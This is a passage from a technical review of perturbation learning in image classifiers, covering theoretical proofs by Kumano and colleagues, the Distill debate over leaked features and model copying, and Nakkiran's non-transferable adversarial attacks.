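Kumano and colleagues prove that, when the targets are random, the new network agrees with the first one on most inputs as the number of images and the input dimension $d$ grow. The exceptions are inputs, such as the training images, that strongly resemble a few training images but do not weakly resemble many others. The proof also assumes that an input's similarities to images of the two classes do not largely cancel in $f_{bdy}$.

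The perturbation size needed is easy to calculate when all the images are orthogonal, have length $R$ and get equal weights. Suppose that a test input has the same weak similarity to every image of one class, and the opposite similarity to every image of the other. With random targets, the contributions of the mislabelled images mostly cancel, and the perturbations usually outweigh them once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $R/N$. If every label is flipped, the images' contributions all count against the first network's prediction, and the perturbations outweigh them only if $\epsilon$ exceeds $R/\sqrt{N}$. For 10,000 images of length 100, these thresholds are 0.01 and 1.

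But the proof also limits $\epsilon$, because adding the same vector to many images makes them less orthogonal. Kumano and colleagues show that $\epsilon$ can grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$, but in practice it is usually proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. In the equal-length case, their condition keeps $\epsilon$ below 1% of $R/\sqrt{N}$. An $\epsilon$ that small is enough for random targets if there are many images, but it is never enough for flipped labels, where the new network would reverse the first network's answers.

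This gap is serious because flipping labels is the two-class version of the fixed shift, which is the stricter test of the feature claim. To cover flipped labels, Kumano and colleagues add the assumption, in an appendix, that each image is the sum of a robust and a non-robust part and that the first network uses only the non-robust parts. If those parts have a small length $r$, the threshold in the equal-length case falls to $r/\sqrt{N}$, which a permitted perturbation could exceed. However, their argument considers only test inputs made entirely of non-robust parts. A real picture of a frog also has visible frog features, which the new network has learned to associate with the wrong class.

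### Perturbations on random noise

The result is stronger when the perturbations are added to random noise instead of natural images. Kumano and colleagues draw every pixel of $N'$ noise images uniformly between −1 and 1, choose random targets, and add the perturbations computed from the first network. The new boundary has the same two terms, with the noise images in place of the mislabelled ones. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the noise term is at most $\sqrt{d}/N'$ and the perturbation term is at least $d/\sqrt{N' N}$.

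For large $d$ and $N'$, the new network agrees with the first one on any given input with probability at least 99.99%, provided the input is not too close to the boundary. It also classifies all of the first network's training images correctly, although it was never trained on a natural image. The proof no longer needs the assumption about cancelling similarities, but it does require $d$ to exceed $N'^2$. With 1,000 noise images, each image would need more than a million pixels.

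In experiments, far fewer dimensions were enough. Kumano and colleagues trained the first network on 1,000 artificial images with 10,000 entries each. They then trained a new network on 10,000 noise images with perturbations of length 0.78, about 1.4% of the length of a typical noise image. The new network correctly classified 99% of the original 1,000 images. The table shows the results of varying one quantity while keeping the others at these values.

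| Quantity varied | Values | Accuracy on the original images |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 100; 500; 1,000; 10,000 | 63%; 69%; 80%; 99% |
| Perturbed noise images | 1; 10; 100; 10,000 | 52%; 54%; 65%; 99% |
| Original training images | 1,000; 2,000; 5,000; 10,000 | 99%; 98%; 90%; 80% |
| Length of the perturbation | 0.01; 0.05; 0.1; 0.78 | 51%; 59%; 67%; 99% |

Networks trained on the same noise without perturbations scored between 47% and 50%. When the perturbations changed only 5% of the entries, the trained networks still scored 93%. These attacks targeted the network's own output because the weights $\lambda_n$ are hard to compute in practice.

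The original "images" were uniform noise with random labels, so there were no natural classes to learn. The 99% therefore measures how well the perturbations passed on labels that the first network had memorised. A weighted sum of training images contains whatever the first network learned from them, whether or not it generalises to new images.

### Wide networks and lazy training

Kumano and colleagues drop the orthogonality assumption in their second proof. The first network is now

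$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i \, \phi(v_i \cdot x + a_i)$$

where $\phi$ is either ReLU or leaky ReLU. The hidden weights $v_i$ and biases $a_i$ start at random values and change during training. The output weights $\alpha_i$ are random and fixed, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

The proof relies on lazy training, in which a very wide network learns while each hidden unit hardly changes. Because each $\alpha_i$ is small, a single unit has little influence on the output, and training changes the unit little. After training for a time $T_f$, a unit's input has changed by at most about $d\,T_f/\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors. In a wide enough network, almost no unit switches between active and inactive, but the many small changes still add up to a useful change in the output.

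The required network width depends on the loss. The simplest loss is $-y f(x)$, which decreases without limit as an output of the right sign grows larger. For this loss, the width $m$ must exceed $d^2 (T_f + T_g)^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T_g$ is the training time of the new network. The factor $d^2$ alone is about 615,000 for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image.

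### The direction of the perturbation

With this simple loss, and leaving out the biases for brevity, training moves each hidden weight vector to

$$v_i(T_f) = v_i(0) + \frac{\alpha_i T_f}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \, \phi'(v_i \cdot x_k) \, x_k$$

Here $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function, which is 1 for an active ReLU unit and 0 for an inactive one. Each unit therefore accumulates the training images that activate it, with the signs of their labels. Since only the units active at $x_n$ contribute to the input gradient there, a training image $x_k$ counts in proportion to the number of units that it shares with $x_n$. The theorem puts this in the form

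$$r_n \parallel \frac{T_f}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \, \Phi(x_n, x_k) \, x_k + \xi_n$$

where:

- $r_n$ is the perturbation of image $x_n$ from a single gradient step, and $\parallel$ means that it lies along the same line as the right-hand side. The target label decides which way it points.
- $N$ is the number of training images, and $y_k$ is the label of the training image $x_k$.
- $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the average product of a random unit's slopes at the two images. For ReLU, it is the probability that the unit is active for both.
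- $\xi_n$ is a remainder, which comes mostly from the random starting weights. Its length stays bounded up to logarithmic factors.

With a different loss function, each image also gets a weight that depends on its loss during training. The logistic loss, for example, gives more weight to images that the network fits slowly.

For the three-pixel images and a ReLU network, $\Phi$ is 0.5 for an image with itself and about 0.32 for two different images. If we ignore the remainder, the gradient at $(2, 0, 0)$ is parallel to $(0.50, 0.32, -0.32)$ and the gradient at $(0, 0, 2)$ is parallel to $(0.32, 0.32, -0.50)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.93, although the images belong to different classes. The gradients at $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$, which belong to the same class, also have a similarity of 0.93. As in the earlier linear examples, the similarity comes from the weights, not from a shared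 class.

If $\Phi$ varies little and the two classes are the same size, the sum is close to half the difference between their average images. This supports a simple form of the feature claim, since such a difference often helps separate natural images.

The sum is at most about $T_f \sqrt{d}$ long, so the remainder tends to matter less with more training and more dimensions. However, the sum can be much shorter. For $N$ orthogonal images of length $\sqrt{d}$, it is only about $T_f \sqrt{d/N}$ long, so the remainder matters more when there are many such images.

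### Three conditions for agreement

The second proof then compares the first network $f$ with a new network $g$. The new network trains either on the perturbations alone or on the perturbed images, with target labels in both cases. Two functions approximate what the networks compute. For a new network trained on the perturbations alone, they are

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n y_n \, \Phi(x_n, z) \, (x_n \cdot z)$$

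$$\hat g(z) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_n \Phi(r_n, z) \sum_k y_k \, \Phi(x_n, x_k) \, (x_k \cdot z)$$

Both are sums of votes from the original training images, although $g$ never saw those images. With the simple loss and random targets, $f$ and $g$ predict the same class for $z$ with high probability if three conditions hold, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

1. **Margin of the first network:** $|\hat f(z)| > 1 + 1/T_f$.
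2. **Margin of the new network:** $|\hat g(z)| > \dfrac{1}{T_f} + \dfrac{\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}\left(\dfrac{1}{T_g} + \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$.
3. **Agreement of signs:** $\hat f(z)$ and $\hat g(z)$ have the same sign.

The margin conditions exclude inputs near either boundary, where the neglected remainders could change the answer. High-dimensional inputs satisfy these conditions more easily. Both margins can grow in proportion to $d$, while the thresholds stay fixed if $\epsilon$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$. Larger perturbations, more images and longer training also help, but only up to a point, because part of each threshold does not depend on them.

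When the new network trains on perturbed images, the mislabelled pictures add a term to the second threshold that can grow like $d/\sqrt{N}$, so it needs more training images than when it trains on the perturbations alone.

The third condition can fail because $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ weight the images differently. In the three-pixel example, the input $(1, -1.1, 0)$ resembles $(2, 0, 0)$, which pushes the output toward +1, and is opposed to $(0, 2, 0)$, which pushes it toward −1. The first network gives more weight to $(2, 0, 0)$ because that image activates more of the same units as the input, so $\hat f$ is about 0.07. In $\hat g$ the two images have nearly equal weights, so the input's slightly stronger opposition to $(0, 2, 0)$ makes $\hat g$ negative, at about −0.01.

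The signs always agree if all the votes are for one class. With a leaky ReLU of slope 0.5, they also agree whenever one class has more than two thirds of the total similarity between $z$ and the training images, calculated without the factors $\Phi$. The corresponding requirement for ordinary ReLU is stricter.

### Agreement with the first network is not accuracy

None of these conditions involves the true class of $z$. Kumano and colleagues say they consider only whether $g$ can mimic $f$, not whether $f$ classifies its training data perfectly. If $f$ learned random labels or a misleading shortcut, then by the theorem $g$ would make the same mistakes wherever the conditions hold.

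Showing that $g$ classifies natural images correctly also requires knowing how accurate $f$ is. If $f$ is right on 95% of test images and the two networks agree on 80%, then $g$ is right on at least 75%. The proof doesn't give either number for a real dataset. The theorem is also consistent with the view that $g$ copies $f$, because it describes a transfer from $f$ to $g$ and doesn't require the transferred pattern to be useful.

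### Experiments with wide networks

Kumano and colleagues tested the theorem on two artificial datasets and two pairs of real classes. In the first artificial dataset, the classes were clouds of random points whose averages differed by 0.6 in every coordinate. In the second, all the points came from one cloud and had random labels. The real pairs were handwritten 1s and 2s, and T-shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST.

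The experiments used 1,000 training points from the separated clouds, with 100 dimensions, 100 hidden units and perturbations of length 0.01. As the theorem predicts, the new network matched the first more closely in higher dimensions, and a sufficiently wide hidden layer made the match more stable. Without perturbations, the new network's accuracy stayed near the 50% expected by chance.

The settings also reflect how much harder it is to learn from perturbed images than from perturbations alone. With randomly labelled points in 10,000 dimensions, the standard perturbation length was 0.1 when the new network trained on only the perturbations and 10 when it trained on the perturbed points.

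About 100 hidden units were enough in these tests, even with 10,000 dimensions, where $d^2$ is 100 million. The effect therefore does not depend on the width in the proof. But the experiments do not confirm lazy training as the cause, because the theorem does not guarantee it in such narrow networks. Kumano and colleagues chose the best result from several learning rates and did not measure the variation between runs, so the match may be somewhat less reliable than it appears in the charts.

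### How far the proofs reach

The two proofs make different compromises:

| | Orthogonal-data proof | Wide-network proof |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Attack | On the linear boundary | One gradient step on the network |
| Size of the perturbation | At most of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ | Any |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any |
| Width of the hidden layer | Any | Growing with $d^2$ |
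| Activation | Leaky ReLU, no biases | ReLU or leaky ReLU, biases allowed |

Neither result covers the original perturbation-learning experiments, which used deep networks, many classes and repeated PGD steps. With ten classes, a perturbation has to favour one class over nine others, which a single direction with a plus or minus sign can't do. Repeated gradient steps can also matter in a deep network, although they make no difference when the boundary is linear.

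Depth may matter most, because Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their second proof deals only with low-level features, meaning the training images themselves, while deep networks also detect higher-level patterns. A difference between average images should be smooth and might show a recognisable shape, but perturbations from ordinary deep networks usually look like static. Li, Cheng and colleagues also found that the gradients of such networks lie mostly outside the main directions of variation among images. The weighted sum therefore probably doesn't describe well what a deep network's perturbation looks like, even if deep networks pass on what they have learned in a similar way.

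One formula does suggest that training labels enter perturbations in deeper networks too. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one image changes a network's output for another. In the lazy regime, this kernel stays nearly fixed during training, and the theory also covers networks with more than two layers. As *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) describes, Tsilivis and Kempe used it to write the perturbation of a training image as

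$$\eta_i = -\epsilon \, y_i \, \mathrm{sign}\left(A_i^\top H^{-1} Y\right)$$

The matrix $H$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training images, $Y$ contains the image labels, and $A_i$ describes how the kernel changes with the image $x_i$. These perturbations were almost as effective as those from PGD and also fooled other models. The formula generalises the idea that one perturbation depends on the whole training set, but it does not prove that a new network could learn the classes from such perturbations.

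Other recent theory relaxes some of the same restrictions but addresses different questions. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) examines whether ordinary training makes deep networks in the lazy regime robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a three-class model, but the model is linear and leaves out non-robust features.

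*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyses a two-layer convolutional network that learns features, trained on data with both robust and non-robust features. It proves that adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to a student network that learns from a robust teacher, and explains why a highly robust teacher can fail to make the student robust. The student is meant to become robust, unlike the new network in perturbation learning. There still appears to be no proof of perturbation learning for deep networks or for more than two classes.

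## Could the new classifier have learned from leaked visible features or by copying the first model?

The proofs show that a second network can imitate a first one, but they do not identify what it learns from perturbed photographs. In August 2019 *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published comments on the perturbation-learning experiment, and two of them proposed explanations that do not require non-robust features. Goh suggested that the attack adds faint traces of ordinary, visible features of the target class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second network learns from the first network's answers, which would be informative even without perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, replied to both.

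### How a visible feature could leak

Nakkiran gives an example of leakage. Planes usually appear against a blue background, so a gradient step from "dog" towards "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. A small perturbation cannot turn a brown picture blue, so blueness is a robust feature. But if thousands of images labelled "plane" are all slightly bluer, a new network can learn to associate blueness with planes.

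A rough calculation shows how small the change can be and still be learned. Suppose that blueness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across CIFAR-10, that real planes average 1.5, and that each attack towards "plane" adds 0.05 to an image's blueness. With random targets, about 5,000 training images get the label "plane". Before the attack, their average blueness is 0, give or take about 0.014 ($1/\sqrt{5000}$), so a shift of 0.05 is detectable. A classifier that uses this shift to learn that blue pictures are planes will do well on clean photographs, where the difference is 30 times as large.

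With the fixed shift, every image labelled "plane" shows a truck. If trucks average −0.3 on blueness, the attack raises them only to −0.25. The leak is as large as before, but it is too small to offset the trucks' low average, so the classifier learns that planes are less blue than other things.

### How much leaks

Goh measured leakage using features that were certain to be robust, the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Each score is a weighted sum of pixels, so one can calculate exactly how much a perturbation can change it. The scores met Goh's requirement that they stay useful, or at least not become misleading, under any perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 0.25. They also passed an alternative test, which required the classifier's predictions to stay the same under such perturbations for at least 80% of test images.

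Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the perturbation-learning images, using only these ten numbers for each image. It classified 23.5% of clean test images correctly when trained with random targets and 6.81% when trained with the fixed shift.

The 88% that Goh compares with the 23.5% is the original result for Restricted ImageNet. The matching CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%. Guessing would score 10%, so the ten features recover 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because nonlinear robust features might recover more. But the bound applies to what leaked features could supply, and a deep network with better cues might not use them.

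The 6.81% accuracy is below chance, as the truck example would predict. The attacks were up to 0.5 long, twice the length for which Goh had checked the features, so they might have reversed some of the features. But if they had reversed most of them, accuracy would have been above chance.

### Does the fixed shift answer the objection?

Engstrom and colleagues accept that leakage can occur with random targets and rely on the fixed shift instead. Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy with the fixed shift.

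Mistaking one class for another evidently cannot explain the score of 43.7%. In the shifted data, deer carry the label "dog", so a network that had learned only visible shapes would label a clean dog correctly if it mistook the dog for a deer. But when the perturbations came from a robust model and the new network relied mainly on visible content, it scored only 5.8% on the true labels.

The reply therefore succeeds on the main point, that something other than leaked robust features teaches the new network. A second part of it is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if attacks added only a slight trace of non-robust features, new networks would still rely mainly on the visible content, whereas theirs matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones. Nakkiran repeated the fixed shift with ordinary PGD, an 18-layer residual network and larger perturbations:

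| Limit on the perturbation | True test labels | Shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Change to each value, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |

In the second row, the new network relied mainly on the visible content, but it still predicted the true label far more often than the other eight unshifted labels, which averaged about 4.5% each. So the non-robust cue is present in both rows, but whether a network relies more on it than on the visible object depends on the attack and the training.

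### Later tests of leakage

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, ran both designs as a control for leakage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 46.8% with random targets to 21.9% when each class had a fixed wrong target. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 49.2% to 38.3%. The drop does not directly measure the amount of leakage, because fixed targets both remove the help from leaked features and add misleading visible content.

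Springer and colleagues also question whether visible and non-robust features can be sharply separated. They built test images in which, as far as possible, only a robust network's features predicted the class. A network trained with fixed wrong targets should do badly on these images, because it learned to associate robust features with the wrong classes. On the ImageNet subset it scored between 21.8% and 25.4%, about twice the 11.1% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10 the scores were only slightly above chance for images built with robust networks.

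They conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a perturbation could contain these parts without any leakage in Goh's sense, because an attack can still reverse the network's response to them.

Universal perturbations, which apply one pattern to many images, are more vulnerable to this objection. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images with such patterns, using ten broad ImageNet classes and limiting the change to each pixel value to 8/255. With random target labels, universal perturbations gave 26.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 78.7% for perturbations made separately for each image. When the target labels were a fixed shift of the original ones, universal perturbations gave up to 19.1%.

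Park and colleagues also improved on Goh's measurement by using the internal features of deep networks instead of a linear classifier's scores. They kept these features fixed and trained only a final linear layer on the images with universal perturbations and random targets:

| Source of the fixed features | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 36.9% |
| Standard network, different starting weights | 35.0% |
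| Standard network, different architecture | 26.4% |
| Robust network | 22.3% |

The network trained from scratch beat chance by 16.5 points, and robust features alone recover 12.3 of those points. Leakage could therefore explain much of the result for universal perturbations, but the fixed-shift score and the better results from standard features indicate that it does not explain all of it.

Another of their tests provides evidence against leakage. If a universal perturbation consisted mainly of faint robust features, enlarging it should eventually make a robust network respond. The standard network predicted the target class more often as the perturbation grew, but the robust network did not respond at any scale.

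### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace's objection also applies to the fixed shift. The labels in perturbation learning look wrong to people, but they are the first network's predictions for the perturbed images. A new network trained on enough of these predictions might reconstruct the first network's decision rule, much as in distillation, where one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

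To show that a network can learn from mislabelled images without perturbations, Wallace trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it reached 63.1% test accuracy. The network then labelled all 50,000 training images, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with the labels it had given them. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of clean test images correctly.

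A new network can learn from the first network's wrong answers because those errors are not random. A cat that the first network labels "dog" probably looks more like a dog than a cat it labels "ship" does. The wrong labels therefore group the cat pictures by which other class they resemble, and the new network can learn the features behind those resemblances.

In another experiment, Wallace trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, where it reached 99.1% accuracy, and had it label images from an unrelated dataset, the clothes in Fashion-MNIST. A dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these digit labels classified 91.04% of real test digits correctly, and 94.5% after Wallace adjusted the clothing images to match the average brightness and contrast of the digit images.

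A third experiment removed natural features. Wallace drew 32 random points in a square, gave each one of two labels at random, and trained a small network until it got all 32 right. An attack then moved each coordinate by up to 0.12. Wallace trained a new network on the resulting adversarial examples, using the labels the first network now gave them. The new network got 23 of the original 32 points right. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time.

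The random labels contain no rule that could apply to new points, so this experiment shows copying without any feature that generalises. But the first network had also trained on the 23 points, so the copy recovered memorised answers. In the original perturbation-learning experiment, by contrast, the new networks classified photographs that neither they nor the first network had seen.

### Can a network copy another without learning its features?

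Engstrom and colleagues reply that their results hold across different architectures, so the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights. They argue that the remaining explanation is the transfer of features, which is their own hypothesis. In their example, a mediocre network associates green backgrounds with frogs and misclassifies a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on that mistake learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs. They add that ordinary training could also count as distillation from the people who labelled the photographs.

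More recent work on subliminal learning supports the first part of the reply. In subliminal learning, first described by Cloud and colleagues, a student network picks up abilities from teacher outputs that seem unrelated to those abilities. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the teacher learns to classify handwritten digits but also has extra outputs with no role in the task. The student is trained only to match those extra outputs on random noise, without any digits or class labels. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that with three extra outputs, the student classifies more than 50% of test digits correctly.

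In subliminal learning, a student copies a teacher without visible or task-related features in the training data, but only if both start from the same initial weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that if the extra outputs reveal enough about how the teacher's weights have moved, the student's first training step goes partly in the same direction. The theorem covers one step, but in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the alignment stayed weakly positive throughout training and contributed to the student's ability. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a student with different starting weights lacks the internal structures needed to trace the outputs back to their cause. In perturbation learning, the second network starts from new random weights, so this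 mechanism cannot explain the results.

Even without copying weights, a student can reproduce a teacher's input-output behaviour, including answers that the teacher merely memorised, so useful features are not the only remaining explanation. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random data, where nothing could generalise. They then trained students on the probabilities that the teachers gave to part of these data. The students recovered memorised labels for data that they had never seen, in some cases all of them. The effect persisted across architectures but depended strongly on how the teacher's probabilities were softened, whereas perturbation learning gives the student only one definite label per image.

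Engstrom and colleagues also argue that the training images provide too few labels to determine a deep network. The argument uses the VC dimension of a type of classifier, which is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier this is about the number of inputs, so a modest set of labelled points can determine it. The VC dimension of deep networks is larger than the number of training images. They cite an earlier failed attempt by Milli and colleagues to reconstruct an 18-layer residual network from its predictions on random noise.

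This argument shows that exact reconstruction isn't guaranteed, but Wallace's explanation requires only a rough copy that works on ordinary images. Training on the clothing images with digit labels was enough to reach 91% accuracy on digits. Counting labels also leaves out what the perturbations reveal. In a linear model, for example, a single perturbation of limited Euclidean length is parallel to the weight vector, so it reveals more about the model than any one label could.

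Better evidence comes from perturbations that Nakkiran built to fool one network but not others. The first network assigns nearly all the images perturbed this way to their labels, as it does with PGD examples, yet a new network trained on them does not learn the true classes. So training on wrong labels that match the first network's predictions is not always enough to copy it. Copying can explain the difference only if some directions are easier than others for a new network to learn, and the features that networks have in common are obvious candidates for the easier directions.

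### Where the two accounts agree and differ

If the second network is a copy of the first and classifies new photographs well, then its score for "frog" is a function of the image that correlates with the label in natural data, which is how Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature. A copied rule works on clean images only if it relies on patterns that predict the classes. Both explanations can be true, because copying describes how the second network got the rule and the feature account explains why the rule works.

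They differ over where the information lies. In Wallace's experiment with unaltered pictures, it lies entirely in which label goes with which picture. With random targets, the label $T$ is independent of the original image $X$, so for a perturbation $\delta$

$$I(T; X) = 0, \qquad I(T; X, \delta) = I(T; \delta \mid X)$$

Wallace is right that networks can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but that does not explain the random-target result, where the second network can learn about the labels only through the perturbations.

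Because the formula conditions on $X$, people can still disagree about what kind of information a perturbation carries. It might contain a pattern of the target class that is recognisable on any background. Or it might only move the image across the first network's boundary, in which case it is informative only when combined with that image.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) develops the second possibility. It pictures natural images as lying on a thin sheet (the manifold) in the much larger space of all possible images. The first network's boundary runs close to the sheet and bends slightly around it. In the model's example of cats and guacamole, it passes a distance $\epsilon$ below each cat and $\epsilon$ above each guacamole:

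1. The attack moves each cat down by $2\epsilon$, across the boundary, and gives it the label "guacamole". It moves each guacamole up by $2\epsilon$ and labels it "cat".
2. The second network places its boundary $\epsilon$ above each displaced cat, which is $\epsilon$ below the cat's original position.
3. By the same reasoning, its boundary lies $\epsilon$ above each original guacamole, so the clean images fall on the correct sides.

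The second network therefore learns nearly the same boundary. The paper presents this as a simpler account that does not necessarily contradict the feature-based one, and it associates directions off the sheet with non-robust features. But natural images do not vary exactly perpendicular to the sheet, so a pattern in that direction could not predict their classes. The strict form of the geometric account therefore conflicts with the feature claim.

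The picture also assumes that the bends are in the right places around *new* images, which requires the networks to have learned something that generalises. The main problem the paper leaves open is why perturbations transfer between classifiers that were built and trained differently. Shared features would explain this.

### Evidence that could separate them

The theorems of Kumano and colleagues predict that the new classifier will imitate the first network whether that network has learned real classes or memorised random labels, so they cannot settle the question.

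Showing that the second network repeats the first one's mistakes would not be enough to establish copying, because two networks that both use green as a sign of frogs will both misclassify the same horse on grass. A better test would train the first network to give some answers that no useful feature could produce. One could assign random wrong labels to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, train the first network until it has memorised them, and make adversarial examples only from the remaining images. After training on those examples, the second network would classify clean versions of the mislabelled images, which it has never seen. If perturbations pass on only useful features, it should give the true classes about as often as for other new images, and the memorised labels no more often than a network trained without those labels would. If they pass on the whole decision rule, it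 should give the memorised labels more often than that. The proportions in a mixed result would show how much of each kind of information the perturbations transmit.

To test the geometric account, one could split each perturbation into a part along the directions in which natural images vary and a part perpendicular to them, then run perturbation learning with each part alone. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* already reports such a split for attacks. In its examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the network's answer, while the other part had little effect.

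That result depends on how the paper estimated the sheet. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, at a high compression rate. Compression tends to discard fine texture, which varies among natural photographs and may well predict their class, so some useful non-robust features could have ended up in the perpendicular part. A convincing test would have to check that the perpendicular part of clean photographs does not predict their labels.

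Moving perturbations to a different background also tests whether they depend on their original images. Kumano and colleagues did this with random noise, but their experiments succeeded only for digits and clothes, so the question remains open for colour photographs.

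## Are there adversarial perturbations that carry no class features?

In 2019, Nakkiran built adversarial perturbations that fool one network almost every time but rarely fool another. A new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing useful about the target class. These perturbations are the strongest counterexample to the idea that every adversarial perturbation contains class features.

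### An attack that spares other networks

An ordinary attack towards a class $t$ adds any pattern that raises the attacked network $f$'s score for $t$. Some of these patterns also affect other networks, presumably because those networks learned them from the same data, while the rest affect only $f$. Nakkiran wanted an attack that uses only the patterns specific to $f$, so the method needed a way to detect the shared ones.

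For this purpose Nakkiran trained ten more 18-layer residual networks, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The attack then takes PGD steps to lower a combined loss, where $y$ is the true label:

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the true label $y$. The second term's gradient is close to zero while those ten networks are confident in $y$. If a step adds a pattern that they also respond to, their confidence in $y$ falls, the gradient grows, and the next steps tend to remove the pattern. If only $f$ responds to the pattern, the gradient stays close to zero and the second term does not remove it.

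Nakkiran checked whether the results fooled a freshly trained network that was not among the ten, then repeated perturbation learning with the fixed shift:

| Limit and attack | Attacked network gives target | Fresh network gives target | Learner's accuracy, true labels | Learner's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each value 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each value 8/255, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
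| Euclidean length 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean length 2.5, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the learner relied on the visible objects and applied the shifted labels to them.

The fixed shift alone cannot show that the perturbations contain no class features, because the visible objects can outweigh weak ones. This happened with perturbations from a robust model, from which a new network learned something about the true classes only when the targets were random. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* therefore runs Nakkiran's attack with both kinds of target. The new networks scored 7.8% with the fixed shift and 11.3% with random targets, compared with 33.4% and 62.0% for ordinary PGD. The 11.3% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the network must have learned almost nothing useful about the target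 class.

The label claim may still hold for these perturbations. Anyone with the attacked network can recover the target from the perturbed image, since that network outputs it about 99% of the time. Neither experiment tested whether a new classifier could learn to read the target from perturbations of unseen images.

### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran also looked for a case in which the data contain no brittle features. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are either all black (every value is −1) or all white (every value is +1). Each value then gets random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images get the wrong label. A classifier that uses average brightness would always name the right colour, even if an attacker changed every value by almost 0.9.

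An 18-layer residual network was far more fragile after training on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per value flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after its first pass through the data. Nakkiran's explanation is that the network first learns the simple rule and then has to memorise roughly 1,000 wrong labels. A mislabelled white square differs from the other white squares only in its noise, so the network must become very sensitive to small differences.

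Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove a general version of this effect in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. If a classifier fits every label in a large enough training set, and some of those labels are wrong at random, an attacker can fool it on at least a quarter of inputs. This is because most of the densely populated parts of the input space will contain a mislabelled training example, which the attacker can reach with a small perturbation.

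However, "large enough" can mean an impossible number of images. For handwritten digits and a limit of 0.2 per pixel, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem needs more than $10^{784}$ images. The theorem does not explain the squares either. Two noisy squares of the same colour typically differ by almost 0.2 in at least one value, so a test square has no mislabelled neighbour within 0.01. The fragility must come from how the network fits the wrong labels, which affects its answers far from the mislabelled squares. Paleka and Sanyal also conclude that the biases of particular models make label noise more harmful than their theorem requires. Their experiments suggest that human labelling mistakes do less damage than random ones at the same rate, so the squares may overstate the problem for real datasets.

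Whether the squares lack non-robust features depends on the definition. Ilyas and colleagues require only a useful feature that a small perturbation can reverse, and the trained network's output is one if the network still labels most clean squares correctly. Nakkiran considers this definition empty because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on inputs very close to them. The squares have no non-robust features in Nakkiran's stricter sense, which requires features to reflect the geometry of the data, not the choice of classifier.

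### The reply

Engstrom and colleagues accept both constructions and distinguish two possible worlds. In the first, a network gives weight to a pattern that means nothing in natural images, and the attack exploits it. Better training, with less overfitting for example, could then remove adversarial examples. In the second, the attack reverses patterns that the network needs for its accuracy on clean images. They had claimed that standard attacks, though not necessarily all adversarial examples, work in the second way, so fixing bugs will not be enough to make networks robust.

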